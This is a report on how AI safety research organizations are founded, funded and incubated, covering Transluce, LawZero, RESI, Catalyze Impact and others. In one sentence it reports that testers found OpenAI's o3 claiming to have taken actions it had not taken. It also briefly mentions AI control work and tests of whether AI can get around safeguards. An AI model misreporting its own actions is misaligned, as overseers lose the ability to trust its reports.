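On its first day, Transluce released tools that use AI to examine other AI systems, along with detailed reports on how they worked. Outsiders could soon try the tools. One user asked a model how many times the letter r appears in "berry", and it answered zero. One of the tools showed that neurons associated with Indian currency were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

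Transluce had its first result ready at launch, but its founders had clearly been building for some time beforehand. Launch dates are therefore a poor starting point for measuring speed, because founders who wait until they have something to show will look faster than those who announce their plans first.

Transluce took on customers and policy work later. About a year after launch, its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* reported that more than 25 organizations had used Docent, its software for analyzing what AI agents do. Transluce's testers had also found that OpenAI's o3 model tended to claim it had taken actions it hadn't taken. Transluce had hired Conrad Stosz, former head of the US government's center for AI standards, to lead its governance work.

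Transluce was by then earning about 20% of its funding and wanted to raise $11 million for the year, including $2 million through Manifund. It hoped to turn the earned revenue into a sustainable business while donors paid for work in the public interest. Unlike Apollo, which became a company so that it could serve more customers, Transluce sells some services as a nonprofit and has no investors to share the income with.

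### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. Mila, a large AI research institute he had founded, helped incubate it. At launch, LawZero had more than a dozen researchers and about $30 million from donors, roughly 200 times Timaeus's first grant.

It also had an agenda, based on the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and several colleagues had proposed. This system would explain and predict events without having goals of its own or acting in the world. One use would be to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm, so that developers could block actions whose risk was above some limit.

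Timaeus had used a small grant to test its main assumption before it raised millions, whereas LawZero's donors paid for a large team before its system had been built, relying on Bengio's record and his argument. LawZero's approach is reasonable if building a useful prototype takes a large team, but its donors will learn whether the idea works much later and at much greater expense.

### New founders in 2026

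Several of the organizations that appeared in 2026 also have well-known founders. Shafi Goldwasser, another Turing Award winner, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence with fellow cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help start it. The nonprofit is in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Early codes were repeatedly broken and patched until cryptographers worked out exact definitions of security and designed systems that met them under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI's founders, who come from cryptography, hope to define safety for superintelligence in the same way and then design systems that satisfy the definition. An impossibility result would also count as progress if it showed that researchers had posed the problem badly.

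RESI plans to work through groups whose leaders choose their own structure, but when it was first described, it hadn't yet settled on the topics or the leaders. Timaeus's founders started with a narrow agenda and looked for money and senior colleagues, whereas RESI has the senior people and is still choosing its questions. This seems less risky than it would be for unknown founders, since Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan have done this kind of work before. It is still uncertain whether the method used in cryptography will carry over, because a cryptographer can state exactly what an attacker must not learn, but nobody has an equally precise account of what a superintelligent system must not do.

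The other new nonprofit comes from former Google researchers, including Rishub Jain, who had worked at Google DeepMind. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes their plan to keep people at the center of AI oversight while many companies are handing the job to other AI systems. It also gives the main reason to doubt the plan, which is that automated oversight is faster and some studies suggest AI is already better than people at finding weaknesses in models, a lead that may grow.

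A combined system is worth the extra time only if people catch problems that the AI misses. Researchers can test that directly by planting faults in a model and comparing how well AI reviewers and mixed teams find them. Jain and his colleagues could therefore find out fairly early whether their central idea is right. RESI would have more difficulty testing its own central idea that early.

### Eleven organizations compared

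The table adds Goodfire, Resolution, Jacob Tsimerman's institute and two others to the organizations described above. A dash marks missing information. Buck Shlegeris started Redwood Research with two other people, and Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins started FAR.AI. In 2023, Hobbhahn named both organizations among the promising ones of the previous two years.

| Organization | Founders' previous work | First legal home | First known money | Early staff | Latest known state |
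|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, 2021 | Shlegeris: AI safety nonprofit | Nonprofit | – | – | Has a $36 million grant |
| FAR.AI, 2022 | Gleave: doctoral student | Nonprofit | – | – | Secured over $30 million in 2025 |
| Apollo Research, 2023 | Hobbhahn: doctoral student | Sponsored project | Undisclosed sum, then $1.5 million | 15 after a year | Public benefit corporation |
| Timaeus, 2023 | Professor, two people from startups and finance, doctoral student | Sponsored project | $142,000 | 6.5 in mid-2024 | Merged into Resolution |
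| Goodfire, 2024 | Two people from a software startup, one Google DeepMind researcher | Public benefit corporation | $7 million | – | Valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 |
| Transluce, 2024 | Professor, MIT research scientist | Nonprofit | – | – | Nonprofit with some earned income |
| LawZero, 2025 | Professor | Nonprofit | About $30 million | Over a dozen at launch | – |
| Resolution, 2026 | UK AISI and Timaeus staff | Nonprofit | $160 million, partly conditional | Nearly 30 after two months | Expanding |
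| RESI, 2026 | Two professors, one OpenAI researcher | Nonprofit | – | – | Choosing research topics |
| Jain's nonprofit, 2026 | Google researchers | Nonprofit | – | – | Newly launched |
| Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | Professor | – | $10 million | – | Newly funded |

**Team size.** Six of the eleven organizations (Redwood, Apollo, Timaeus, Goodfire, Resolution and RESI) started with at least three people. FAR.AI and Transluce had two founders each. LawZero had one founder but launched with a team, so none of these nine began as one person working alone. The number is unclear for the remaining two. Apollo started with eight members and Resolution with seven founders, while Entrepreneurs First tries to create pairs. The Apollo and Resolution teams mostly came from groups that had already worked together, and a twelve-week matching program can't provide that history.

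**Seniority.** Six of the eleven founding groups included a current or former professor. Timaeus was the only one of the four organizations founded by 2023 that did, compared with five of the seven founded since. Some senior founders reduced their personal risk by keeping a university job, as Murfet did at first and Steinhardt still does. People at AI companies mostly can't do this. Kalai had to leave OpenAI for RESI, so OpenAI's safety work lost him.

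Hobbhahn and Hoogland had both been fellows at MATS, a research training program. Hoogland also co-founded Resolution, so at least three of the eleven organizations have a founder who went through MATS. Other founders may have attended a training program without mentioning it in a short biography. But most of the senior founders had research careers long before these programs existed, so they didn't need one to learn how to do research.

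Timaeus had papers before its launch, Transluce released its tools on launch day, and Apollo took five months to produce its first result. Three cases are too few for a useful average, but they suggest that founders who start with an agenda they have already worked on can have something to show well before their first grant runs out. A group that spends its first six months choosing a question has much less time to produce a result.

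**Initial funding.** The two organizations founded in 2023 started with the smallest known sums, and every later amount in the table is at least $7 million. But big grants and famous founders get more attention, so the table probably leaves out many small organizations that started in 2025 and 2026. Some organizations still receive small grants, such as Lyptus Research's bridge funding in 2026. It is safer to conclude only that nonprofits can now start with very large sums, at least when their leaders are well known.

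**Legal form.** Both organizations founded in 2023 began under a fiscal sponsor. Apollo has since become a company, and Timaeus is now part of a larger nonprofit. Designing an elaborate permanent structure at the start might have wasted their founders' time and money. However, Apollo warned early on that it might become a company, so donors knew this before they gave.

### The groups that never announced anything

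This section covers only organizations that got far enough for people to hear about them. Founders usually leave no public record if they fail to get a grant and return to their jobs, or if they fall out before choosing a name. A contractor mapping the field for MATS found some abandoned websites, but these probably represent a small share of the failed attempts.

Counting only announced organizations can make the success rate look much higher than it is. Suppose that 40 groups try to start an organization in a year, 10 announce one, and 8 of those are still operating two years later. The survival rate is 80% among announced organizations but only 20% among all the groups that tried. These numbers are invented because nobody knows how many groups try.

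The missing failures also make it risky to copy the successful founders. Suppose 100 groups try to start an organization, 60 of them have at least three founders, and a tenth succeed regardless of size. Six of the ten successful organizations will have at least three founders, even though having a third founder made no difference. The same problem affects the counts of professors and MATS alumni. To learn whether any of these traits help, researchers would need to know how common they were among the groups that failed.

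Timaeus now looks like an obvious success, but if its other funders had also turned it down in 2024, it might have closed after little more than a year and been one of the missing organizations.

A fairer study would select groups by their grants instead of their announcements. It could take every group that received a small first grant in 2023, before anyone knew how it would do, and check what its members were doing three years later. The sample would include Timaeus and groups that spent similar sums but no longer exist. It would still miss people who were turned down for their first grant, unless funders agreed to share rejected applications.

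## Are founders scarce, and can they be trained?

The founders of a research organization choose its questions and judge its results. They also hire, manage, raise money and deal with outsiders. Few people do all of this well, and the mix of work changes as the organization grows.

### The job at 3, 10 and 30 staff

The table outlines the work of a founder who stays in charge throughout. Its budgets use about $200,000 per person, as in the illustrative first-year budget.

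| Part of the job | 3 staff | 10 staff | 30 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Picks one question and works on it | Picks questions for two or three projects | Decides which research areas to start, expand or end |
| Judging results | Checks the code and data | Reads drafts and questions the project leads | Judges the people who judge the results |
| Hiring | Recruits people they know | Runs open hiring rounds | Hires managers, who hire most of the others |
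| Managing | Talks to everyone daily | Up to nine direct reports | About five managers |
| Raising money | $600,000 a year | $2 million a year | $6 million a year, usually from several sources |
| Handling outsiders | A fiscal sponsor and a few advisers | Funders, collaborators, AI companies | The same, plus officials, journalists and an active board |

Suppose each direct report takes two hours of the founder's week, one for a meeting and one for reading their work and sorting out problems. Two people would take four hours, nine would take 18, and 19 would take 38, so the founder has to appoint managers well before the staff reaches 20. A founder with five managers would spend only ten hours a week on them, but would hear about most of the research secondhand.

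Coordination can go wrong much sooner. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, whose author has worked as a part-time chief operating officer, warns that a team of more than two people needs a routine for deciding who does what and by when. Without one, everything has to go through the founder.

Founders also need a different kind of judgment as their organization grows. A founder with three staff needs good research taste, a sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. A founder with 30 needs what Resolution's founders call meta-research taste, the ability to recognize and promote other people who have good research taste. An excellent researcher may be bad at this.

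### What organizations told MATS they needed

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders, for between half an hour and two hours each. Its staff sorted the talents they heard about into three types:

- **Connectors** link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions.
- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and learn from each one what to try next.
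- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful researchers but are best at managing people and projects.

Most small organizations had formed around one Connector, who wanted Iterators to help pursue a new idea and had little use for a second Connector. Groups with fewer than ten staff didn't much need Amplifiers either, partly because they were short of money and partly because the founders could usually manage the staff themselves. Amplifiers became the top priority for organizations with 10 to 30 staff. On this evidence, research vision gets an organization started, and a lack of managers begins to hold it back at around 20 people.

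MATS asked about hiring, so the low demand for Connectors doesn't show that the field has enough potential founders. An organization built around one person's agenda has a reason not to hire someone with a rival agenda. However, MATS suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, and one interviewee complained that many of the "idea guys" didn't have very good ideas.

When MATS Research repeated its 2024 interviews in late 2025, organizations still mostly wanted Iterators, but most technical organizations expected automation to make Connectors more valuable within two years. If they are right, small teams will get more done with less management, and the choice of research question will matter even more. MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 interviewees had predicted the field's needs, but its impression was that the three types had held up and the emphasis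 was shifting.

### How strong is the evidence of a shortage?

Funders say they can't find enough founders. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that it got no promising applications for most of the work it wanted to fund. Nine months later, it was on track to commit over $1 billion in a year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it still saw more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution's founders said a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money. Chen says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that when money is plentiful, organizations, projects, people and good ideas are scarce.

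These sources know the field well, but they all benefit when more people come forward. Coefficient made its complaint in an advertisement for recruiters, Resolution was hiring, and Chen had recently started an incubator called Surplus.

Coefficient Giving has also blamed a lack of staff to investigate grants. It described this as the main bottleneck in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) and mentioned founders in a footnote. According to the footnote, staff find more founders when they spend more time searching, and much of the success so far has come from people outside Coefficient's immediate networks. So at least some suitable people exist but don't apply. Coefficient had also closed a call for proposals to free its staff for headhunting, which makes the number of applications a worse measure of how many people want to found an organization.

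The size of the shortage also depends on the funder's standards. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, complained in reply that organizations appeal desperately for people and then turn away thousands of smart applicants. He was talking about grantmaking jobs, but would-be founders can have the same experience. He also named five existing groups that he thought could use another $10 million well. Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but said that some organizations could do good with more money without meeting Coefficient's standards, and that others were waiting for someone to investigate them.

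The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that few people who meet the largest funder's standard come forward without being asked. Coefficient could test the broader claim that founders are scarce by publishing how many founding teams apply, how many it rejects and why.

### Temperament, status and pay

Ryan Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field attracts many people who are temperamentally unsuited to founding and discourages those who are suited to it. The people most alert to catastrophic risk, he says, tend to be skeptical, cautious and interested in theory, while starting a company takes someone who can charm investors and release an early product. AI safety also grew out of movements led largely by academics and by tech workers who had not built organizations. In his view, these movements still admire original research more than the ability to raise money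 and organize people. Research jobs therefore bring more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, so people who could do either tend to choose research.

Kidd warned that much of this was opinion with less support than he would like, and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder. His main evidence was a list of eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Beth Barnes of METR and Hobbhahn. He took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige more than building things.

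Shlegeris's simpler explanation was that a safety organization mostly produces research and depends on hiring talented people, so its chief executive has to follow the research closely. He compared this to Elon Musk knowing a lot about rockets, which nobody finds odd. But he also gave Kidd some first-hand support by admitting that he was keener on original research than was ideal for Redwood, and that status pressures probably led him to make some worse decisions.

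Other commenters disagreed about how much status founders have. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, thought founders already had a lot of status, at least once their organization had some momentum. A field-builder knew quite a few competent builders who had drifted away, partly because of how the community treated people in operations. Both could be right if the founder of a research organization shares in the prestige of research but a chief operating officer or the head of a training program does not. In that case, low status would explain a shortage of operating partners better than a shortage of research leads.

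Research leads have reasons besides a cautious temperament to stay in their jobs. Hobbhahn observed in 2023 that people with experience leading research usually worked at big AI companies, which gave them computing power, strong colleagues and large salaries, and that they rarely left to start something. Coefficient now thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by founding their own projects.

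One commenter thought caution was a virtue in AI safety founders. Investors like founders who take big risks because an investor can lose only the money they put in, the commenter argued, while a safety organization could do as much harm as good. Kidd replied that most new safety organizations would find it hard to do much damage, given how much effort the rest of the economy already puts into making AI more capable. His exceptions were another major AI developer and a toxic advocacy group. The commenter's argument also doesn't distinguish caution about harming others from caution about one's own career. A founder can quit a secure job and still be very careful about what the organization publishes.

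Kidd said that about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, which makes founders look less rare. He did little to encourage them beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting anyone interested to come and see him. At a 10% rate, the 126 people MATS offered places to for summer 2026 would eventually include about 13 founders. The alumni didn't necessarily found research organizations, though, and Kidd expected that most of those who founded something were already interested in doing so.

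Another commenter preferred "reluctant founders", researchers who see work that needs doing, can't do it all themselves and end up building a team. He expected people whose main ambition is to build something large to follow the preferences of funders and AI companies, because they get no market feedback on whether what they build is useful. He doubted that Kidd's suggestions, such as more podcast interviews with founders and more events for founders, would attract reluctant founders. A direct approach from a funder who has read their papers seems more likely to attract them.

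### Can people learn by founding?

Hobbhahn accepted that people with both the entrepreneurial skill to build an organization and the technical judgment to steer it might be fairly rare. But he thought people could learn to lead research, and that good management depended mostly on whether an organization made it a priority. Plenty of books cover management, and a new manager can start with the basic advice and improve by experimenting. He also thought many people were waiting for someone else to commit, and would join quickly if one person took charge.

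Nanda recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organization, especially a research organization. Founders constantly have to make hard judgments without a mentor to defer to, and they may never get clear feedback on the bad ones. He thought most attempts to found organizations in his area, interpretability, were doomed. He was happy for people without much AI safety expertise to join someone who had it, but he struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

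A reader asked whether Apollo had one. Someone replied that its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, was highly experienced and had joined soon after the start, but another commenter could find no AI safety work in his career history. Hobbhahn had come from a doctorate. Apollo therefore looks like an exception to Nanda's rule, though its starting team was unusually large and many of its members had already worked together.

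Kidd pointed out that Nanda had relatively few papers and no significant mentoring experience when MATS first invited him to be a mentor. Kidd now considers him one of the most effective mentors in the field. This is a good argument for giving people responsibility early, but a weaker one for having them found organizations, because MATS finds the fellows and runs the program around its mentors, while a founder has to arrange everything.

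Kidd eventually agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations. He still thought people could learn on the job in training programs, advocacy and product development, which might require surprisingly little experience. A critic replied that someone who doesn't understand a field shouldn't be building it.

MATS's interviews suggest that founders can learn management through ordinary work experience, and many industries train people in it. Learning to choose research questions takes much longer, because the best training is to spend a lot of time reasoning about AI safety with experts, who are busy. Experts also find this ability hard to recognize in others. Most of the 2024 interviewees who discussed how to judge it trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. In 2025, organizations said three-month fellowships were often too short to tell independent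 researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

Someone who already has good research judgment can learn to manage three people by managing them. Learning to choose research questions by founding an organization is much riskier, because a bad choice uses up the whole team's time and may take a year to become obvious. Those mistakes do less damage in a job under a good research lead.

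### What research on company founders adds

Economists have much better data on company founders than anyone has on founders of AI safety organizations. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined US administrative records on firms, workers and owners, and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new companies were 45 on average when they started. The results were similar for high-technology companies, startup hubs and companies whose founders eventually sold them or took them public.

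The average age of successful founders doesn't prove that age helps, because founders in general might be about as old. The finding on experience is more useful because it compares two groups. Azoulay and colleagues found that founders who had worked in the same industry before succeeded at much higher rates than founders who hadn't. Kidd's remark that plenty of profitable startups come from people just out of college can be true and still be a poor guide to whom a funder should back.

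The finding supports Nanda more than Hobbhahn, but it applies only partly to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues measured whether companies grew or were sold successfully, and an AI safety nonprofit can grow quickly by pleasing funders without learning anything important. Few people have spent even ten years in this young field, so a funder that insisted on the long industry experience common among company founders would have almost nobody to choose from. Related experience may be a reasonable substitute. Daniel Murfet had little background in AI safety before Timaeus, but he had spent years leading mathematical research.

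### Dividing the founder's job

If few people can both set a research agenda and run an organization, two cofounders can split the work. Suppose 60 of the field's roughly 600 technical staff could set an agenda, 60 could run an organization, and the two abilities are independent. Only about six people would have both. But if pairs can split the work, people with either ability could start 60 organizations, six with a single founder and 54 with two.

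Kidd and Nanda both support pairings like this, and the commenter who worked on field-building thought people underused them. Operating partners can come from outside AI safety, so the limit becomes the number of people who can set an agenda. Pairing doesn't increase that number, and most of these people already have useful jobs.

The partners also have to get along. Several growing organizations told MATS that people with research vision seemed less willing to compromise, so they hired managers for their people skills and left the vision to existing leaders. A research lead who finds compromise difficult may be the hardest person to share authority with, but also has the most to gain from an operating co-founder. Incubators can introduce potential co-founders, who still need to do real work together before either quits a job.

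A founder who would rather keep control can hire someone to run operations. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations* recommends this as an early hire for many researchers, who otherwise fill more visible gaps first and never get back to their research. Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried about finding such people, but he discovered that many good ones wanted to enter the field. Larger organizations, though, say that chief operating officers are among the hardest people to find. The difference is probably seniority, since many more people can run payroll and contracts for a staff of five than can manage an organization's growth from 40 people to 80. But an employee can leave at short notice, and is less likely than a co-founder to tell the boss that the agenda isn't working.

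Management training is cheaper and suits a research lead with a handful of staff. MATS suggested courses and coaching for people who already have some talent for managing, and recommended that Connectors work on their people skills too. Training won't solve the problem for a founder who has 19 direct reports and needs managers, or for one who dislikes managing and will avoid it. A research lead who doesn't want to run an organization could instead direct one research area at Resolution, reporting to Geoffrey Irving.

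MATS considered it almost impossible to hire AI safety Connectors from the general population, but found that organizations had often successfully hired Amplifiers with little exposure to the field. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. For a group working on alignment theory, an experienced person from another industry is therefore more promising as an operating partner than as a research lead.

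An outsider could lead some other projects alone. Several gaps on Coefficient's list, such as software to stop the theft of AI models, depend heavily on computer security expertise. Twenty years in security may be the relevant industry experience for founding that kind of organization, and a colleague can supply the knowledge of AI risk.

Experienced outsiders find it hard to get into AI safety, however. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven organization leaders and talent specialists. It reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. Most of the professionals came to the interviewers through an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably misses people who had an easy time. The interviewees' difficulties still help explain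 why a funder that waits for applications may see few senior outsiders. Headhunting removes part of the difficulty because the recruiter brings a project, funding for it and a reason to think this particular person should lead it.

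## Do incubators and founder programs work?

A program can help first-time founders find a co-founder, experienced advisers and donors. At least half a dozen programs now do this for AI safety, and most of those that have finished a cohort report good results. It is hard to tell how much the programs contributed to those results, because they choose people who already look likely to succeed.

### Catalyze Impact

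Alexandra Bos started the nonprofit Catalyze Impact specifically to create AI safety research organizations. In 2023, Bos and two colleagues asked donors on Manifund for $635,000 to bring 20 people together for three months. Nearly half of the money would have paid for participants' housing and stipends.

The obvious template was Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that starts nonprofits in areas such as global health and animal welfare. Bos had recently placed in roughly the top 3% of its more than 1,000 applicants. Charity Entrepreneurship chooses the ideas itself, and recommended six new ones for its eight-week cohort in February 2026, whereas Catalyze's participants bring their own.

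By mid-2024 Catalyze Impact had raised about $130,000, enough for a modified version of the program, and it ran the pilot that winter. It asked applicants for either a preliminary plan for a research organization or a willingness to join someone who had one. It wanted researchers and engineers, generalists who could handle work such as finance and hiring, and people who could do some of both. Under the original plan, a panel of outside experts would judge the proposed agendas by how promising they were, how clear their path to impact was and how well they could scale.

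The first phase ran online in November and December. Participants tested possible co-founders by doing projects with them, which also helped them develop their proposals. At the end of the phase, they decided whether to commit to a partner, and Catalyze decided whether to admit the pair to the next phase. The remaining participants worked together in London in January. They had mentors, introductions to Catalyze's network of donors and investors, and a stipend if they requested one.

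Catalyze Impact reported more than 200 applicants and 11 organizations from this pilot. By 2026 it had incubated about 15 organizations, most of which had raised six- or seven-figure sums. The table lists the original 11 as Catalyze Impact introduced them, with any later news from 2025.

| Organization | Founders named | Plan | Money sought | Later news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luthien | 1 | Turn AI control research into usable software | $500,000 | Raised nearly $190,000 |
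| Wiser Human | 2 | Test whether AI can get around safeguards | $400,000 | Raised $15,000 from Catalyze's donors |
| Lyra Research | 1 | Automate safety research | $100,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal Research |
| Unnamed startup | 1 | Automate safety research | $400,000 | Founder co-founded Coordinal Research |
| AI Leadership Collective | 2 | Run fellowships for AI company staff | $264,000 for six months | One founder had a funded communications project |
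| TamperSec | 1 | Build tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Up to $2 million | – |
| More Light | 1 | Protect insiders who speak out about AI companies | About $700,000 | – |
| Aintelope | 2 | Copy the brain's mechanisms for cooperation | 475,000 (no currency given) | – |
| Live Theory | 1 | Develop research methods that adapt to context | $100,000–500,000 | – |
| Anchor Research | 1 | Test AI agents over days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | – |
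| Netholabs | 3 | Record mouse brains, as a step toward emulating brains | Unspecified investment | – |

The online phase was mainly meant to help participants find a co-founder, but seven of the 11 organizations named only one founder. Two of those seven soon combined when Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, who ran the unnamed startup, founded Coordinal Research together. Both wanted to automate safety research. Mehta credited Catalyze's co-founder matching and couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the program. This is the best evidence that the matching worked for someone, although Catalyze had first introduced their projects as separate organizations.

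Catalyze advertised the pilot for technical research organizations but ended up with a broader group. More Light and the AI Leadership Collective planned to do other kinds of work, and TamperSec was building a product.

Bos named Luthien, Wiser Human and Coordinal as promising examples in 2025. By then they had raised about $315,000 in total, less than a quarter of the $1.4 million their founders had sought. Few programs publish a target before they start, but in 2023 Catalyze publicly aimed for at least 30% of its organizations to raise over $1 million each within a year. The 2026 figure doesn't show whether it met that target, because "six or seven figures" covers everything from $100,000 to nearly $10 million.

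After the online phase, 66% of participants said the program had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time, and 85% said so after the London phase. But people who hadn't found a suitable partner had probably left by then, so the percentage could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

They also estimated that Catalyze had sped them up by 11 months on average. The program lasts about three months, so they thought the same progress would have taken more than a year without it. This is plausible for someone who would have had to look for a co-founder while doing another job, but none of them had tried founding an organization both with and without the program.

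### How the other programs differ

Several other programs take founders who are further along or already have impressive careers.

| Program | Whom it takes | What it gives | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldon Lab | Startups in AI security and assurance | Investment, and help with products, governance and early customers | First batch raised over $10 million |
| Halcyon Futures | Leaders from business, policy and academia | Money, co-founder introductions, board members | Over 20 organizations, with over $300 million in later funding |
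| Constellation Founders Residency | Three to six teams with a tested plan | Six months of desks in Berkeley, an adviser, introductions | First listed cohort starts in January 2027 |
| def/acc at Entrepreneur First | People who want to build defensive technology | Co-founder matching and investment | – |
| Fifty Years' 5050 AI | Scientists, researchers and engineers | Help becoming founders, suggested ideas | 78 companies across all 5050 programs |

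Seldon Lab said in its Manifund application that companies in its first batch had won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. It planned to take five to ten teams for its second batch and advertised a demo day with six.

Halcyon is both a nonprofit and a venture fund. According to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, McCormick was a partner at a firm managing more than $1 billion before founding Halcyon. The $300 million total comes from his profile on Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. Goodfire, which Halcyon helped launch, has raised over $200 million, so the total may depend heavily on one company. According to Granted AI, Halcyon has also advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety.

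Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that houses more than 25 organizations, used to run a four-month program, the Constellation Incubator, that accepted people who were still looking for an idea. Its new residency does not accept them. Constellation argues that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that founders struggle more after they have a plan and perhaps some money but before they have staff and connections. It says good people nearby and frank feedback are scarcer than money at that stage. It provides no money, takes no shares and expects most teams to arrive with funding.

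Fifty Years, the venture firm that led Apollo Research's seed round, published *Build an Aligned AI Future*, which describes five companies the firm would like to back. One would protect models from theft, and another would let outside researchers study a model without being able to copy it. Fifty Years suggests a first step for each company, so a scientist without a business idea has somewhere to start.

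New programs for people just starting out are still appearing. Talos Network is piloting an incubator for AI policy organizations in Europe. AI Safety Founders planned to start a two-week co-founding program in San Francisco on December 3, 2026, barely a week after it learned it had funding. Two weeks is enough for people to meet and try a small project, but Hobbhahn recommended testing a founding team for half a year.

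In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, keesbrinkmans (2026) recalls that announcing the program everywhere produced only five signups in two days, three of them spam. Emailing selected people worked much better, and the organizers filled 30 places and rejected some strong applicants. Muthu describes a similar experience in *Hacking away at p(doom)*, about a safety hackathon at Entrepreneur First. The organizers feared they had set their standards too high until they contacted people directly on LinkedIn.

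Coefficient Giving is trying this on a larger scale with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that includes talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days run with other organizations. A program that persuades people to consider founding may therefore be useful even if its classes teach them very little.

### Would capable founders succeed without help?

Good founders may not need these programs. Most of Apollo's founding team had worked together before, and Resolution's founders already had colleagues, reputations and an agenda. Incubators can also choose people like this and then take credit for their success. This risk is greatest for Halcyon, which looks for people who have already accomplished a lot, and for Constellation, which wants a tested plan and references.

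Ryan Kidd's reasons for giving Catalyze $15,000 in 2023 are a partial reply. Many MATS fellows and alumni had told him they were interested in founding an organization, but most had no entrepreneurial experience and knew few suitable co-founders. A very good researcher can have both problems. Kidd's argument is convincing for a researcher with a promising agenda and no co-founder, but it applies much less to the established leaders whom Halcyon recruits.

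Kidd also had doubts about Catalyze. He thought there might not be enough experienced researchers to create many viable organizations right away, so he recommended a small trial before a large program. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, and he pointed out that funders might judge MATS partly by what its alumni went on to found.

When several programs help the same organization, each can count it as a success. TamperSec's founder had support from Catalyze, Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and def/acc. Any one of them might have been decisive, or he might have needed only one.

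Seldon has been unusually specific about its impact. When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Manifund about the counterfactual impact of its first batch, co-founder Esben Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment. That is about 6% of the $10 million the companies raised, though Kran separately said that Seldon had made one company's successful funding round possible. He also said that Seldon had kept out a predatory investor, helped companies reincorporate as public benefit corporations and influenced their products, but had less effect on their strategic direction because the founders had strong opinions.

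Keeping out a bad investor could matter more than the $565,000. Kran guessed that this investor might have had a 40% chance of destroying a worthwhile mission within two years, but nobody can check that guess, and a founder with a good lawyer might have refused the investor anyway.

A program can be worthwhile even if most of its successes would have happened without it. Suppose it takes 20 people, 10 of whom would have founded a lasting organization anyway, and its help raises the number to 12. The program would have caused only two of those 12 successes. At Catalyze's proposed budget of $635,000, each additional organization would cost about $318,000, which is less than a third of the illustrative first-year budget for a team of five. The program would also use five person-years of participants' time, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what those people would otherwise have done and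 how good the two extra organizations are.

### Do programs favor familiar agendas?

Making it easier to start an organization doesn't necessarily make it easier to start the ones the field most needs. If a program has to choose quickly, a proposal that extends well-known work has an advantage over one that experts don't yet understand. Catalyze's planned criteria had this problem because they favored agendas with a clear path to impact and a way to scale, and an agenda can be valuable before anyone can see either.

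The end of a program adds more pressure. Participants who will soon have to convince donors can't spend several months finding out that their first idea was wrong. A six-month limit on looking for a new approach has a similar effect, because people will prefer one that can produce results in that time. Two years of guaranteed salary would give them more freedom. At the illustrative budget's founder salary of $150,000 a year, that would cost $300,000 per person before taxes and benefits, compared with the roughly $7,300 per person that Catalyze originally planned to pay in stipends.

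Catalyze accepted some unusual organizations into its pilot, including Aintelope, Live Theory and Netholabs, whose plans few other safety organizations were pursuing. But two of the three organizations that Bos highlighted, Luthien and Wiser Human, work on the established agenda of AI control, and the third automates research. Catalyze may have been fairly open to unusual plans and its donors less so, although some of the other organizations may have raised money later.

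An earlier program, Refine, was designed to find unusual research agendas. Conjecture, a London AI company, hosted it in 2022, and Adam Shimi worked with five people for three months on new approaches to alignment. It had only one cohort. Two of the five later founded organizations: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, and Tamsin Leake started Orthogonal, a small group working on alignment theory. Timaeus built its agenda on singular learning theory, in which Daniel Murfet was already an expert, so Refine deserves at most part of the credit. Still, Refine's record suggests that a program can contribute to organizations that start well after it ends.

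A program can instead choose neglected ideas itself, as Charity Entrepreneurship and Fifty Years do. Like venture creation, this approach suits security products better than alignment theory.

### What studies of accelerators have found

Researchers know more about startup accelerators because there are many of them and company results are easier to count. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (2018), Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gives young companies cash and shared office space. The program also chose a smaller group of participants for schooling, which included regular meetings where the founders discussed their progress.

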